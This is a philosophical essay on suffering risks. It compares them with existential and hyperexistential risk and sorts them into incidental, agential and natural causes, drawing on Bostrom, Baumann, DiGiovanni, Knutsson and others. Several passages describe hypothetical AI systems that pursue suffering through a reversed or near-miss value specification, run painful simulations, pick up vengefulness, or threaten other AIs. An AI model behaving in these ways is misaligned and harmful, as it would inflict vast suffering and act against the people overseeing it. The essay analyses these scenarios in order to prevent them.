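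However, the table covers only existential risks, so it treats every s-risk as existential. It has no cell for the 10^25 unhappy beings in a happy future, or for the camps that close after a million years. In *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, MichaelA (2020) warns against presenting one of these concepts as if it fitted entirely inside another. Overlapping circles suit these cases better than a table. The top row of LessWrong's table goes in the overlap, and the camps go in the part of the s-risk circle outside it.

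### Whether to keep the two categories apart

The best practical reason for separating them is that a single category hides differences that matter to decisions. Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. Suppose that one policy leaves a 10 percent chance of painless extinction, another leaves a 9 percent chance of a universe full of suffering, and both otherwise lead to a universe full of happiness. Under maxipok, the second policy is better because it has a 91 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. But with the values used above, the first policy is worth 0.9 × 200 = 180 units in expectation, and the second is worth 0.91 × 200 − 0.09 × 200 = 164. Even someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally should prefer the first, and anyone who gives more weight to suffering has a stronger reason to.

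Bostrom presents maxipok as a rule of thumb, not an absolute principle, and he accepts that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. But people use rules of thumb when they don't have time to work everything out, and maxipok can mislead them if they forget this caveat. Under maxipok, an empty universe and a universe of torture count as the same kind of failure, and the future with 10^25 unhappy beings counts as a success.

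Existential risk is a very mixed category even without s-risks. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, complain that Bostrom's original definition covers both extinction in a nuclear war and a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. They argue that defining existential risk by lost value ties the whole field to one group's values, and want researchers to study catastrophes separately from the question of which futures are good. Definitions of s-risks also involve value judgements, since they single out suffering as the thing to measure. But people who disagree about whether a world without further technological progress would be a tragedy could still agree on how much suffering it would contain.

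The two categories also require partly different work. Daniel thinks artificial sentience and superintelligent AI matter much more for s-risks than biosecurity or asteroid deflection. A funder who asks only for projects to reduce existential risk may receive many good proposals that do nothing about suffering.

On the other hand, a strict separation could worsen the existing confusion between existential risk and extinction risk. If all the terrible futures that humanity survives go under another heading, people will have even less reason to remember the part of Bostrom's definition that goes beyond extinction. Both fields could then neglect permanent dictatorships, which might involve great misery but not an astronomical amount. To avoid the confusion, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what one means and keeping "existential risk" for the broader idea.

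Treating s-risks and existential risks separately could also hinder shared work, particularly on AI safety. Althaus and Gloor urge people who worry about suffering to cooperate with those who want humanity to have a long future. MichaelA says that discussing the concepts in complete isolation may sometimes be a missed opportunity, though not a mistake. The two groups can work together on the problems they share even if s-risks are not a subset of existential risks and each group also has problems of its own.

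It therefore seems best to treat the categories as overlapping and to report separate figures for them. In 2013 Bostrom described estimates of 10 to 20 percent for total existential risk this century as fairly typical. Two people could both say 15 percent for very different reasons, one thinking almost entirely of extinction and the other mostly of futures full of suffering. A forecaster could avoid this ambiguity by giving a figure for each of the four cells in LessWrong's table and a fifth for s-risks that leave most of humanity's potential intact.

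## Hyperexistential risk, dystopia and fates worse than extinction

Some existential catastrophes would leave the universe in a state worse than emptiness. In the talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) raised a "hyper existential catastrophe like some hell scenario" as an exception to his maxipok rule. If the risk of such a hell were large, he said, people might want to accept slightly more existential risk overall to make the hell less likely.

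In a footnote to their Center on Long-Term Risk article, Althaus and Gloor mention Bostrom's term right after crediting Tomasik with the idea of an s-risk. The two ideas are close but are defined by different tests. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a page on the reference site Arbital, defines a hyperexistential risk as an AGI that would bring about something worse than "quickly killing everyone" and turning the universe into paperclips. The benchmark here is extinction, whereas in most definitions of an s-risk it is the suffering on Earth so far.

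Suppose an AGI tortures all eight billion people for fifty years, then kills them. This is plainly worse than killing them quickly, so it meets Yudkowsky's definition. But the torture adds up to 4 × 10^11 years of suffering, which is about the same as the earlier rough figure for all humans so far and much less than the figure for animals. It is not an s-risk because it does not "vastly exceed" past suffering.

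The LessWrong entry on s-risks describes hyperexistential risk as the risk of "fates worse than death" on an astronomical scale, which excludes the fifty years of torture. The entry leaves open whether every hyperexistential risk is also an s-risk. Some may not be, because things other than suffering may also make a future bad. Someone who thinks servitude is bad in itself, however it feels, could consider a universe full of contented slaves worse than an empty one.

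The EA Forum wiki entry *Hellish existential catastrophe* treats "hyperexistential" as another name for a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential and also creates negative value on an astronomical scale. This also differs slightly from Yudkowsky's idea. For example, humanity might lose a possible future worth 200 units and get permanently stuck with 3 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, where even one unit is astronomical. This outcome seems to fit the EA Forum's definition, because most of the potential is gone and the suffering is vast. But if happiness and suffering are weighted equally, it is still worth 1 unit more than extinction, so it does not fit Yudkowsky's definition.

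### Keeping AI designs away from hell

Yudkowsky uses the term "hyperexistential risk" in a principle of AI design, which is that an AGI's design should be so different from any design that would cause a hyperexistential catastrophe that no simple error can turn one into the other. Suppose engineers give an AGI a complete description, V, of what humans value. If an error reverses the sign, the AGI pursues −V and seeks out whatever we would find worst. Someone who wants to extort something from the AGI can also use V to work out the most effective threat.

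Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy to the AGI's goals, a harmless event that it regards as the worst thing possible, such as the existence of a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. If the AGI's goals were reversed, it would fill the universe with these pieces of paper. He thinks the decoy would fail, because the AGI would realise that the event was only likely to happen because its own goals mentioned it, and would leave the decoy out of its successor. He prefers an early AGI that carries out limited tasks, avoids side effects its operators haven't approved, and contains no description of fates worse than death. Reversing that AGI's goals would produce an outcome no worse than a universe filled with paperclips.

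Readers on Arbital raised two good objections. First, an AGI that puts death and everything worse under one label would have no reason to choose extinction over hell, and would not help a dying patient who begged for death. Second, a machine probably could not learn what people value without learning what they hate, since finding out whether someone values being free of pain involves comparing that state with pain. Yudkowsky's proposal deals with part of this by having people label examples without distinguishing death from anything worse, though he accepts that subtle problems would remain.

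The principle assumes that an AGI is unlikely to create hell by accident. Yudkowsky argues that most simple goals would lead an AGI to rebuild the universe in a way that merely kills us, and that only an AGI that wants or identifies particular terrible outcomes would produce them, though he adds "we sure hope so". Althaus and Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk article, argue that more arrangements of matter would involve strong suffering than would contain anything we value highly. Both claims could be true if lifeless arrangements vastly outnumber miserable ones, and miserable ones outnumber good ones. But an AGI could cause suffering without aiming at it, for example by simulating suffering minds because the results were useful. Keeping a description of hell out of the AGI would not prevent this.

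### The zero point

To call an outcome "worse than extinction", we need a zero point, a level of value at which having something is no better or worse than having nothing. An empty universe is a natural choice for zero. A future is then worse than extinction if its total value is negative. This assumes that we can compare a populated universe with an empty one, and that we can add up the good and bad in the populated one.

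Extinction may not have a value of exactly zero. Knutsson distinguishes the process of becoming extinct, which may involve a great deal of suffering, from being extinct. If extinction happens "quickly", in Yudkowsky's wording, the process involves little suffering, but most people think everyone's death is bad in itself. People may also value things other than experiences, such as scientific achievement or the survival of a culture, so they could prefer a mostly miserable civilisation that makes great discoveries to an empty universe.

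The table shows three futures that each contain 10^25 miserable lives. Suppose this much suffering is enough to count as an s-risk, and extinction has a value of zero. For a classical utilitarian, a miserable life is as bad as a happy life is good. The first suffering-focused view counts a miserable life as a thousand times as bad as that, and the second gives happiness no positive value.

| Happy lives alongside the 10^25 miserable ones | Classical utilitarian | Misery counts 1,000 times as much | Happiness has no positive value |
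|---|---|---|---|
| none | worse than extinction | worse than extinction | worse than extinction |
| 10^27 | better than extinction | worse than extinction | worse than extinction |
| 10^35 | better than extinction | better than extinction | worse than extinction |

In the middle row, the classical utilitarian subtracts 10^25 from 10^27 and gets a large positive total. Someone who weights misery a thousandfold gets 10^27 − 10^28, which is negative. They agree about every fact, including that the future contains an s-risk, but only the second considers it hyperexistential. In the last column, every s-risk is hyperexistential.

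The zero point also affects how much extinction risk someone following Bostrom's exception should accept. Let a good future be worth G, extinction zero and a hell −h. A policy that raises the probability of extinction by a and lowers that of hell by b changes the expected value by b(G + h) − aG, so it is an improvement if a is less than b(1 + h/G). If the hell is as bad as the good future is good, it is worth accepting up to two percentage points of extinction risk to remove one of hell. If the hell is a thousand times as bad, the ratio is 1,001 to one, so removing a thousandth of a percentage point of hell would be worth about one percentage point of extinction. This result is hard to trust because nobody can estimate the probability of hell that precisely, and the formula gives no weight to the deaths.

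Many disagreements about whether survival is worthwhile are factual. In their Center on Long-Term Risk article, Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists expected the future to contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. Althaus and Gloor consider this ratio far too high. At that ratio, even someone who gave suffering a thousand times the weight of happiness would expect the future to be much better than nothing. They also warn that a typical future can be very different from the average. For example, if nine futures in ten contain 1 unit of happiness and 2 of suffering, and the tenth contains 1,000 units of happiness and no suffering, expected happiness is 100.9 units and expected suffering is only 1.8. Yet if happiness and suffering are weighted equally, nine in ten of these futures are worse than an empty universe.

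### How the LessWrong entry changed

Earlier versions of the LessWrong entry said it was clear that not all s-risks are hyperexistential. They gave the example of a universe filled with "mildly unhappy experiences", which would probably be an s-risk but very likely not a fate worse than death. By April 2021, the example had become a universe of severe suffering, and the entry said that all s-risks are arguably hyperexistential. The definition of an s-risk had also changed from "suffering" to "intense suffering", so the mildly unhappy universe no longer counted as one.

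The old example was weaker than it looked because it moved from a judgement about someone's life, "worse than death", to a judgement about a whole world, "worse than extinction". Few people with a slightly low mood would rather be dead, because they have friends, plans and a wish to see what happens next. A universe that contained only mildly unhappy experiences would have none of those things. If unhappy experiences have negative value, the total value of that universe would be below zero, and far below if there were enough of them. Denying that slight unhappiness adds up in this way would avoid the problem. An answer on the LessWrong forum does roughly this, arguing that an astronomical total of unhappiness may not be bad in itself if it is spread so thinly that it doesn't break anyone.

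The new argument has a different flaw, because it generalizes from one example to all s-risks. A universe filled with severe suffering is worse than extinction on almost any view, but the outcome in the table's bottom row is not worse according to anyone who gives happiness substantial weight. It still qualifies as an s-risk because definitions of s-risk count gross suffering and ignore the 10^35 happy lives. So the old conclusion was right for most people, although its example was poor, and the new one is right only for people who give happiness little or no weight.

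### Dystopia and totalitarian rule

A lasting dystopia can be terrible without being worse than extinction. Ord's account of unrecoverable dystopia uses the phrase "little or no value", which suggests a total near zero. The EA Forum's *Dystopia* entry defines a dystopia as a civilisation without most of the value it could have had, which would also include hells. The entry takes three types from Ord. An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants, which might arise if competition forced everyone into a way of life they hated. An enforced dystopia is one that some people want and impose on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A desired dystopia is one that most people want, although it lacks something of great value.

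According to the EA Forum entry, North Korea is arguably a real enforced dystopia, though only a local one. If a similar regime ruled ten billion people for a million years and made them suffer half the time, it would cause 5 × 10^15 years of suffering. If only humans count, that is 12,500 times the estimate for all suffering so far, which makes the regime an s-risk. If all vertebrates count, it is one ten-millionth of past suffering, and even after a billion years it would be only one ten-thousandth. So if fish are given equal weight, a totalitarian state confined to Earth would probably not be an s-risk through the suffering of its human subjects alone, however long it lasted.

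A dystopia can also be free of suffering. The EA Forum entry quotes a description of an advanced society that has lost every kind of being whose welfare matters, and is "in a sense" uninhabited. Machines might go on building, trading and inventing, but nobody would be there to enjoy the results or suffer from them. On most views this would be an existential catastrophe, but it is not an s-risk, and it is no worse than an empty universe.

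Astronomical suffering, however, can occur without a tyrant. Suppose ten billion people live around each of a thousand stars, in democracies where everyone is rich, healthy and free. Each person relies on household software containing a million suffering subroutines, which nobody knows or cares about. There are then 10^19 victims at any time and 10^25 years of suffering over a million years, as much as in the earlier example of prison camps around a thousand stars. The citizens could vote to end the suffering, but political freedom gives them no reason to notice the victims, who cannot vote.

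Whether this civilisation is a dystopia depends on how much the subroutines matter. According to the EA Forum entry, the classification can vary with the moral theory because the concept is about missing value. If a subroutine's suffering matters as much as a citizen's happiness, the suffering outweighs the happiness by a million to one, and the civilisation is a desired dystopia that is far worse than extinction. If it matters a billionth as much, the suffering cancels out only a thousandth of the citizens' happiness.

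### Personal disasters, extinction and missing happiness

Knutsson, a philosopher at Stockholm University and the Center for Reducing Suffering, approaches these comparisons without adding up the value of whole futures. His 2025 paper begins with personal disasters, such as serious illness, bereavement or living through a famine. If we understand the term broadly enough, he says, an s-risk is a risk of a very large number of personal disasters.

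Knutsson also counts the deaths and suffering of those alive at the time of extinction as personal disasters, and ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because there are more of them. In his view, the absence of happy people afterwards is neither a disaster nor a risk. He finds it unreasonable to call the condition of a lifeless planet a disaster, or to say that it would be one if the planet stayed lifeless. Extinction would also destroy things that already exist, such as a species or a culture, but he doubts that these have value apart from their effects on individuals. He therefore does not treat extinction as a separate moral concern.

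People who value future happiness will reject the second step. They may agree that a lifeless planet contains nothing bad, but still think a flourishing civilisation would make it much better. Knutsson therefore offers an argument from the ethics of risk that doesn't require them to deny positive value. It uses the idea of a "pure benefit", one that doesn't reduce anything bad. It seems right to drive a little less carefully than usual to get a badly injured person to hospital, even though this slightly endangers pedestrians, but wrong to endanger them in the same way just to make someone else's pleasure more intense.

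Knutsson thinks that efforts to fill space with happy people resemble the second drive. The victims of a terrible future could not have consented to the risk. They would probably also be different individuals from those in the good future, so they never had a chance to benefit.

He concludes that we should consider all these risks together, since reducing one can increase another. Measures to prevent extinction or create future happiness should generally also reduce, or at least not increase, personal disasters and s-risks. Preventing great wars would meet this condition. Helping the victims of a war of aggression might also meet it, if the help relieves their suffering now and makes them better able to defend themselves, because this could also discourage later wars.

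The limit is harder to apply when the aims conflict. Suppose that deflecting an asteroid would save eight billion people but, by allowing humanity to survive, raise the probability of an s-risk by one in a million. On Knutsson's account of extinction, the asteroid threatens eight billion personal disasters, so we should treat it like any other threat of mass death. But deflecting it would also increase an s-risk, which under the limit we should generally avoid. His "generally" leaves room for an exception, and hardly anyone would let the asteroid hit. But to justify the exception, he would need to say how much additional s-risk is acceptable to prevent a given number of deaths, and he doesn't do so in the paper.

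## Sorting by cause: incidental, agential and natural

Two futures can contain the same amount of suffering for very different reasons. A trillion digital minds might be in pain because a dictator enjoys it, or because a company has found that pain makes them learn faster. Both futures could be equally large and equally far below extinction in value, but anyone who wanted to prevent them would have to do different things. Baumann therefore sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. His three classes date from December 2018, and several later introductions to the subject repeat them. They amount to the possible answers to two questions:

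1. Did an agent bring the suffering about? If not, the s-risk is natural.
2. If an agent did, was the agent aiming at the suffering? If so, the s-risk is agential. If not, it is incidental.

An agent here is anything that pursues goals, including people, governments and some AI systems. Baumann's main example of natural suffering is the suffering of wild animals, provided nobody put them where they are. If people spread wildlife to other planets, he would call the resulting suffering incidental.

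### Suffering as a side effect

In an incidental s-risk, an efficient way of reaching some goal causes a great deal of suffering that nobody intends. According to Baumann, the agents responsible are either indifferent to the suffering or would prefer a painless method in theory but are unwilling to make the sacrifices it requires.

An agent uses the painful method whenever the extra cost of the painless one is more than the agent would pay to avoid the suffering. An indifferent agent would pay nothing. If a painless design made digital workers 5 percent more expensive, an owner willing to pay only 2 percent more to avoid their suffering would still choose the painful design, and the workers would suffer just as much as under an indifferent owner. If the painless design were 1 percent cheaper, even the indifferent owner would choose it. DiGiovanni applies the same reasoning to forced digital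 labour, arguing that an s-risk from this cause is unlikely by default if it is very easy to design minds that work without suffering, but that if it is hard, some agents may have too little incentive to make the effort.

Baumann also divides incidental s-risks by motive, the first being economic production. His example is factory farming, where the cheapest way to meet the demand for animal products happens to make the animals miserable. DiGiovanni adds slavery. Corporal punishment aside, he says, slaveholders generally did not intend their victims' suffering, but permitted it because they gave the victims so little moral consideration. A future civilisation might treat digital minds the same way to get its computing done.

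The second motive is information. Researchers already experiment on animals, and an advanced AI system might simulate great numbers of minds to learn about human psychology or to predict what other agents will do. DiGiovanni explains why many different civilisations might want such simulations. More detail makes the forecasts more accurate, but it may also make the simulated creatures sentient. To learn what aliens might be like, a civilisation could simulate the evolution of life on many worlds, with countless generations of animals suffering in each. Here a painless method might be less accurate as well as more expensive, because a simulation of evolution without hunger or injury would be a poor guide to how real aliens had evolved.

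The third motive is entertainment. Baumann points to gladiator fights and public executions as evidence that many people enjoy violence. Films and video games satisfy the same taste without victims, as long as the characters feel nothing. This motive is the hardest to class as incidental, because some of the audience may want the suffering to be real.

### Suffering as an aim

The simplest agential s-risk comes from sadism. Baumann hopes that few future agents will take pleasure in hurting others and that laws and social pressure will restrain those who do, but he thinks new technology could multiply the harm each of them causes. DiGiovanni argues that even if sadists are rare, they may be unusually good at gaining power, because psychologists have found that sadism tends to occur together with narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). Sadists could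 therefore be a much larger minority among rulers than in the general population.

Baumann's next cause is hatred between groups, which in extreme cases becomes a desire to harm the other side as much as possible. A related cause is retribution, which can arise without group hostility from the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. DiGiovanni notes that people commonly want offenders to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation would require. Because such feelings recur throughout history, he doubts that they are specific to one culture and will fade without anyone arguing against them. A dictator might also punish rule-breakers cruelly to display power.

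An agent in a conflict might threaten to cause terrible suffering to make the other side give in. The suffering occurs only if the other side refuses and the agent carries out the threat, perhaps to keep its reputation for following through. Baumann calls such threats deliberate and includes them among agential s-risks, even though the agent may see no value in the suffering itself.

### Daniel's three routes

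About eighteen months before Baumann's typology appeared, Daniel sorted s-risks by type of intent. According to the text from the Center on Long-Term Risk, he was answering the objection that a universe full of suffering is such a specific outcome that it would hardly arise unless someone worked towards it. He agreed that evil intent on that scale was very unlikely, but described two more plausible routes, accident and conflict. Agents competing for the same resources may leave themselves worse off in total (a "negative-sum" interaction), even if they all dislike suffering. In the transcript of his talk, *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, he gives most wars as an example, since the countries that fight them rarely value the bloodshed for its own sake.

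The table shows where his cases seem to belong in Baumann's typology.

| Case | Daniel's route | Baumann's class |
|---|---|---|
| An AI whose final goal is to create suffering | evil intent | agential |
| "Voiceless" digital minds whose makers do not notice their pain | accident | incidental |
| An AI that wants only paperclips and runs sentient simulations to improve production | accident | incidental (information) |
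| The same AI creates worker programs that learn from pain | accident | incidental (production) |
| Matt confines Greta to make her obey | conflict | agential |
| Most wars | conflict | agential, though much of the suffering is a side effect |
| Wild animals on planets that no agent has visited | none | natural |

The two schemes differ most over conflict. Daniel's category of evil intent excludes Matt because it requires someone to value suffering for its own sake. Baumann's agential class also covers people who deliberately inflict suffering for another purpose, so it includes Matt, who used solitary confinement because it would be hard to bear.

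This makes it easy to misapply Daniel's claim that evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of what we should worry about. Suppose accidents account for 60 percent of the expected suffering from s-risks, conflict for 35 percent and evil intent for 5 percent. If all the suffering in the conflicts were deliberate, agential s-risks would account for 40 percent of the total, eight times the share for evil intent. So someone could accept everything Daniel says about sadists and still think agential s-risks deserve a lot of attention.

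*Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) uses "agential" more broadly than Baumann does, for dangers from anyone who might cause an existential catastrophe with advanced technology "through error or terror". A laboratory accident would be an agential risk in that sense, but not in Baumann's.

### How later writers changed the classes

DiGiovanni keeps Baumann's three classes but says much more about AI, mostly under the agential heading. He describes several ways an AI system might come to cause suffering on purpose. Training might favour a disposition to harm others, or the system might pick up vengefulness from human writing. Several AI systems with different goals might fail to reach a compromise and hurt one another's interests as a tactic. There could also be a near miss, in which engineers almost succeed in giving an AI good values but make an error that leaves it promoting suffering.

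DiGiovanni classifies near misses as agential, which shows that he applies the second question to the AI and not to its makers. The engineers want to prevent suffering but mistakenly build an AI that pursues it as a goal. From their side the outcome is an accident, and the way to prevent it would be better engineering, as with any other accident.

The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in its profile *S-risks* (2022), credits the three kinds to Baumann's organisation, the Center for Reducing Suffering, but classifies indifference to other groups differently. It describes agential s-risks as coming from actors who intentionally cause harm, and lists indifference among their possible reasons, along with hatred and negative-sum strategic interactions. Baumann places indifference under incidental s-risks.

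Baumann's placement of indifference is better. Indifference can explain why someone fails to avoid causing harm, but it doesn't give them a reason to aim for harm. The profile's examples support him, because it lists factory farming as incidental while describing humanity as almost completely insensitive to the welfare of animals. If indifference made an s-risk agential, a larger version of factory farming would belong to both classes. The profile may use "intentionally" loosely to include harm people knowingly allow, but then most incidental s-risks would become agential.

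DiGiovanni also mentions indifference as a reason future civilisations might leave wild animals on other planets to suffer, which he classifies as a natural s-risk. Because these three writers between them mention indifference under every heading, it is a poor guide to how suffering began, though it explains well why people allow it.

Strategic interactions can also fall under more than one heading. Two rival powers might each run millions of painful simulations to predict the other's next move. Both would be better off if neither did, so the interaction is negative-sum, but neither wants the simulated minds to suffer or gains anything from their suffering. By Baumann's definition this is an incidental s-risk, whereas a threat to torture the same minds unless the rival surrendered would be an agential one.

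### Whether the classes cover everything without overlapping

Any suffering either has an agent behind it or doesn't, and any such agent either aims at it or doesn't, so these two questions cover every case. But Baumann describes the classes more narrowly. He says that agents who cause incidental s-risks are either indifferent or unwilling to pay for a painless alternative. The makers of Daniel's voiceless minds might be neither. They might care a great deal and have plenty of money, but not know that the minds can suffer. Ignorance is therefore a third attitude, and unlike indifference, more information would help correct it.

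Baumann's wording also requires the suffering to come from an efficient way of achieving a goal. Rozas goes further and describes incidental s-risks as resulting from something "highly beneficial for some agents". A faulty computer that went on copying suffering minds after its owners had died would not fit that description, because it would benefit nobody. DiGiovanni's definition covers this case better, because it requires only that the suffering be a side effect of what some agent did.

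The definition of the natural class also has a gap. Baumann describes natural suffering as occurring without any "powerful" agents. If Stone Age peoples on a million planets tortured their captives, the two questions would make the case agential, because these peoples are agents and want their captives to suffer, but Baumann's wording would make it natural, because none of them is powerful. DiGiovanni writes only of "agents". Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, writes of "moral agents", which normally means beings who can be held responsible for what they do. If a paperclip-making AI is not a moral agent, its painful simulations would be natural s-risks. This is surely not the intention, since Ajantaival presents the wording as a summary of DiGiovanni's. It seems simplest to count any agent that causes the suffering, however weak or amoral.

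If failing to stop suffering counts as causing it, a civilisation that could rescue the captives and didn't would be a cause of their suffering, and natural s-risks would exist only where nobody could help. A bibliography summary labelled "AI-generated" mentions a distinction in Baumann's 2018 article between "s-risks by action and omission". The 2022 text has no such distinction, so either he removed it or the summary is wrong. In the current version, suffering that people merely fail to prevent still counts as natural.

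The classes can overlap when applied to whole scenarios. In a slave economy of digital minds, 90 percent of the suffering might be incidental, caused by overwork, and 10 percent agential, caused by deliberate punishment. It therefore makes more sense to sort the suffering than the scenario. The shares may also change over time. Baumann warns that war tends to strengthen sadism, tribal hatred and the desire for revenge, so a conflict that began over resources could end in cruelty for its own sake.

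A different overlap comes from DiGiovanni's wording. He calls an s-risk incidental if the agents "were not trying to cause large amounts of suffering", and agential if some intelligent being causes it intentionally. In a world with a trillion households, each owner might punish a single upload as Matt punished Greta. Each owner intends one victim's suffering, but nobody is trying to cause a large amount, so the scenario meets both definitions. Judging intent separately for each victim avoids the overlap. Somebody intended each victim's suffering, so the s-risk is agential even though nobody planned the total.

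### What the sorting is for

Baumann wants researchers to ask which types of s-risk involve the most expected suffering, which are easiest to prevent or most neglected, and which measures work against each. The case for sorting by cause is that a remedy for one type may do nothing about another. A cheap way to build digital workers that feel no pain would protect them from an owner who only wanted their labour, but a sadist would not use it. For agential risks, Baumann points out that societies today pass and enforce laws, such as bans on extortion, and that this seems to work fairly well. Such laws work less well against a ruler who controls the courts.

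A remedy for one type of s-risk can also make another worse. DiGiovanni thinks that making AI systems do what their users intend would reduce the risk that an uncontrolled AI runs painful computations for its own purposes. But it would also make AI more useful to malevolent users, and partial success might make near misses more likely. Persuading people to care about more kinds of beings could reduce incidental and natural s-risks, along with some agential ones. But if an AI trained to share that concern promoted suffering by mistake, more kinds of beings would suffer.

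The agential class seems too broad to guide the choice of remedies. Checks on who can gain power might stop a sadist, but they would not stop two well-meaning governments, or their AI systems, from threatening each other. One proposal against threats is to train an AI to care about a harmless stand-in as well as its real goals, so that anyone threatening it will target the stand-in, but a sadist would not accept the substitute. Daniel's scheme separates these cases, but only Baumann's includes natural suffering. Dividing Baumann's agential class into malicious and strategic s-risks would keep the advantages of both schemes.

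Some remedies do not depend on the type of risk. Knutsson points out that the ability to create vast numbers of new individuals is a basic risk factor, because severe misery would be comparatively limited if the number of individuals could not grow. This ability matters whether the creator is cruel or careless. Ajantaival compares such factors to a poor diet, which raises the risk of many diseases, so doctors can give useful advice without knowing which disease a patient would otherwise get. Ajantaival also expects risk factors to worsen one another, and suggests keeping all of them fairly low rather than trying to eliminate any one. Shared risk factors are a good reason not to plan separately for each type, though some dangers, such as a particular error in training an AI, still need a specific remedy.

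Baumann thinks the known examples may be only a small fraction of s-risks, which would make broad measures more attractive. He calls his own examples informed guesses and keeps each one short because people tend to treat the example that comes to mind most easily as typical, and a vivid scenario could distract them from the rest. His lists of motives are therefore open-ended, even if the three classes cover every case. He compares our position to that of medieval scholars, who could hardly have anticipated the atomic bomb. Those scholars could have divided all deaths in war into intended and unintended ones without coming any closer to foreseeing the bomb.

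## Hard cases for the line between intended and unintended suffering

An agent can want suffering for its own sake, merely foresee it as a side effect, or use it as a means to something else. A sadist who tortures a prisoner for pleasure wants the pain itself, so the suffering is clearly agential. A general who bombs a nearby arms factory may injure the same prisoner without wanting anything from him, so that suffering is clearly incidental. Most of the hard cases resemble an interrogator who tortures the prisoner to get information.

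### Ends, means and side effects

Philosophers have studied these differences mainly because of the doctrine of double effect. It holds that people may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even if it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence. He wrote in the *Summa Theologica* that "nothing hinders one act from having two effects, only one of which is intended". The defender intends to save a life, and the attacker's death is "beside the intention". Aquinas added that a defender who uses more violence than necessary acts unlawfully.

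The usual modern example compares a bomber pilot who kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve with one who attacks a military target, knowing that just as many civilians will die. The civilian deaths are part of the first pilot's plan, even if that pilot does not hate civilians.

Suffering caused as a means to something else is hard to classify. PhilPapers' *The Doctrine of Double Effect* groups means with ends, since the doctrine can excuse a side effect but not the same harm "as an intended means or end". Daniel instead groups means with side effects, which is why he doesn't count Matt as evil. Baumann's wording supports both groupings. In his incidental class, nobody is "actively trying to cause suffering per se", which is also true of anyone who uses pain only as a means. But his agential class includes threats, which use pain this way. DiGiovanni is clearer, because he discusses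 AI systems with suffering as "either an intrinsic or instrumental goal" under the agential heading. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry similarly contrasted deaths that someone causes "incidentally" with deaths that someone causes "instrumentally".

Calling suffering a side effect does not excuse it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of a drug is not justified merely because the patient's death isn't the aim. The entry also endorses Michael Walzer's argument that people who foresee harm must accept some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce it. A factory farmer who would spend nothing on the animals' welfare fails that standard without intending any suffering. Using pain as a means does not require malice either. A dentist who probes a tooth and asks where it hurts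 is using pain to get information, and may regret causing it.

### Threats and punishments

Suppose one power threatens to torture a million uploaded minds unless its rival gives up a star system. The rival refuses, and the power carries out the threat. The power doesn't value suffering, and until the refusal it hoped not to cause any. The torture can no longer win the star system, though it may make the power's next threat more believable.

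If a power threatens torture and leaves a machine to carry out the threat automatically, the torture may serve no purpose when it happens. We can call it intentional only because of the earlier decision to build the machine, and even then the intention was conditional. I think a conditional intention is enough. Someone who rigs a gun to shoot burglars intends it to shoot any burglar who comes, while hoping that none will.

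DiGiovanni also classifies such conflicts between AI systems as agential, and adds that they leave all parties worse off after the fact. The parties therefore have a reason to avoid conflict, whereas a sadist has no such reason to avoid causing suffering.

The suffering that punishment causes can be a means or an end. One judge may punish an offender to deter other people from crime, while another may do so because she believes offenders deserve to suffer, whether or not it deters anyone. Baumann lists retribution among agential causes and does not mention deterrence, but deterrent punishment is also intentional harm, so it belongs in the same class. Daniel's scheme would classify the two punishments differently, because only the second judge values the suffering itself.

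Courts often punish people both to deter crime and because they think offenders deserve to suffer. If one year in prison is enough to deter a crime and the court imposes five, Aquinas's remark about excessive force suggests that the other four have another purpose. That purpose might be desert, but the court may also have overestimated how much punishment is needed to deter people. A ruler might also add years to display power, which is another use of suffering as a means.

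Deterrence gives a ruler no reason to punish more than necessary, but the necessary punishment can be very large. Suppose a ruler wants everyone who considers a crime to expect a month in prison, on average, and the police catch one offender in a thousand. The sentence must then be 1,000 months, or about 83 years. Better policing would allow a shorter sentence, but a ruler who finds digital prisons cheaper than police might prefer the long one. Such a system would cause a great deal of suffering unless it deterred nearly everyone.

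### Forced labour and slavery

Matt uses Greta's suffering as a means, so forced labour of this kind counts as agential for Baumann and DiGiovanni. He might reply that he intends only to change her mind, and that the misery of solitary confinement is a side effect. This reply raises what philosophers call the problem of closeness, which is the difficulty of finding a principled difference between a harm that is part of someone's means and a harm that is only very close to those means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the problem has no clear solution. Matt's reply is still weak, because the confinement changes Greta's mind by being hard to bear.

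The suffering is more plausibly a side effect in another of Daniel's examples, in which an AI creates worker programs that learn from suffering as people learn not to touch a hot plate. If the signal that steers the programs away from mistakes could work without anyone feeling it, the pain is a side effect and the case is incidental. If the signal works only because it hurts, the pain is as much a means as Greta's confinement. Deciding which is true would require a better understanding of what conscious pain contributes to learning.

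Slavery is also hard to classify. DiGiovanni treats the suffering of enslaved people as mostly unintended, with corporal punishment as the exception. He is right that an owner who underfed people to save money gained nothing from their hunger. But the exception may be larger than he suggests, because punishment also controls people who never receive it. If an overseer whips ten of the hundred people on a plantation, the other ninety work in fear of being next, and the owner relies on that fear. The grief of a family broken up by a sale was a side effect if the owner only needed money, but a means if he sold a child to punish the parents.

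Suppose, for illustration, that punishments caused 10 percent of the suffering under slavery, fear of punishment caused 30 percent, and overwork, hunger, disease and other causes accounted for the remaining 60 percent. DiGiovanni's exception would cover only the 10 percent from punishments, but owners used both punishment and the fear of it as a means, which together make up 40 percent. His claim that most of the suffering was unintended would still be true on these figures, but only by a small margin.

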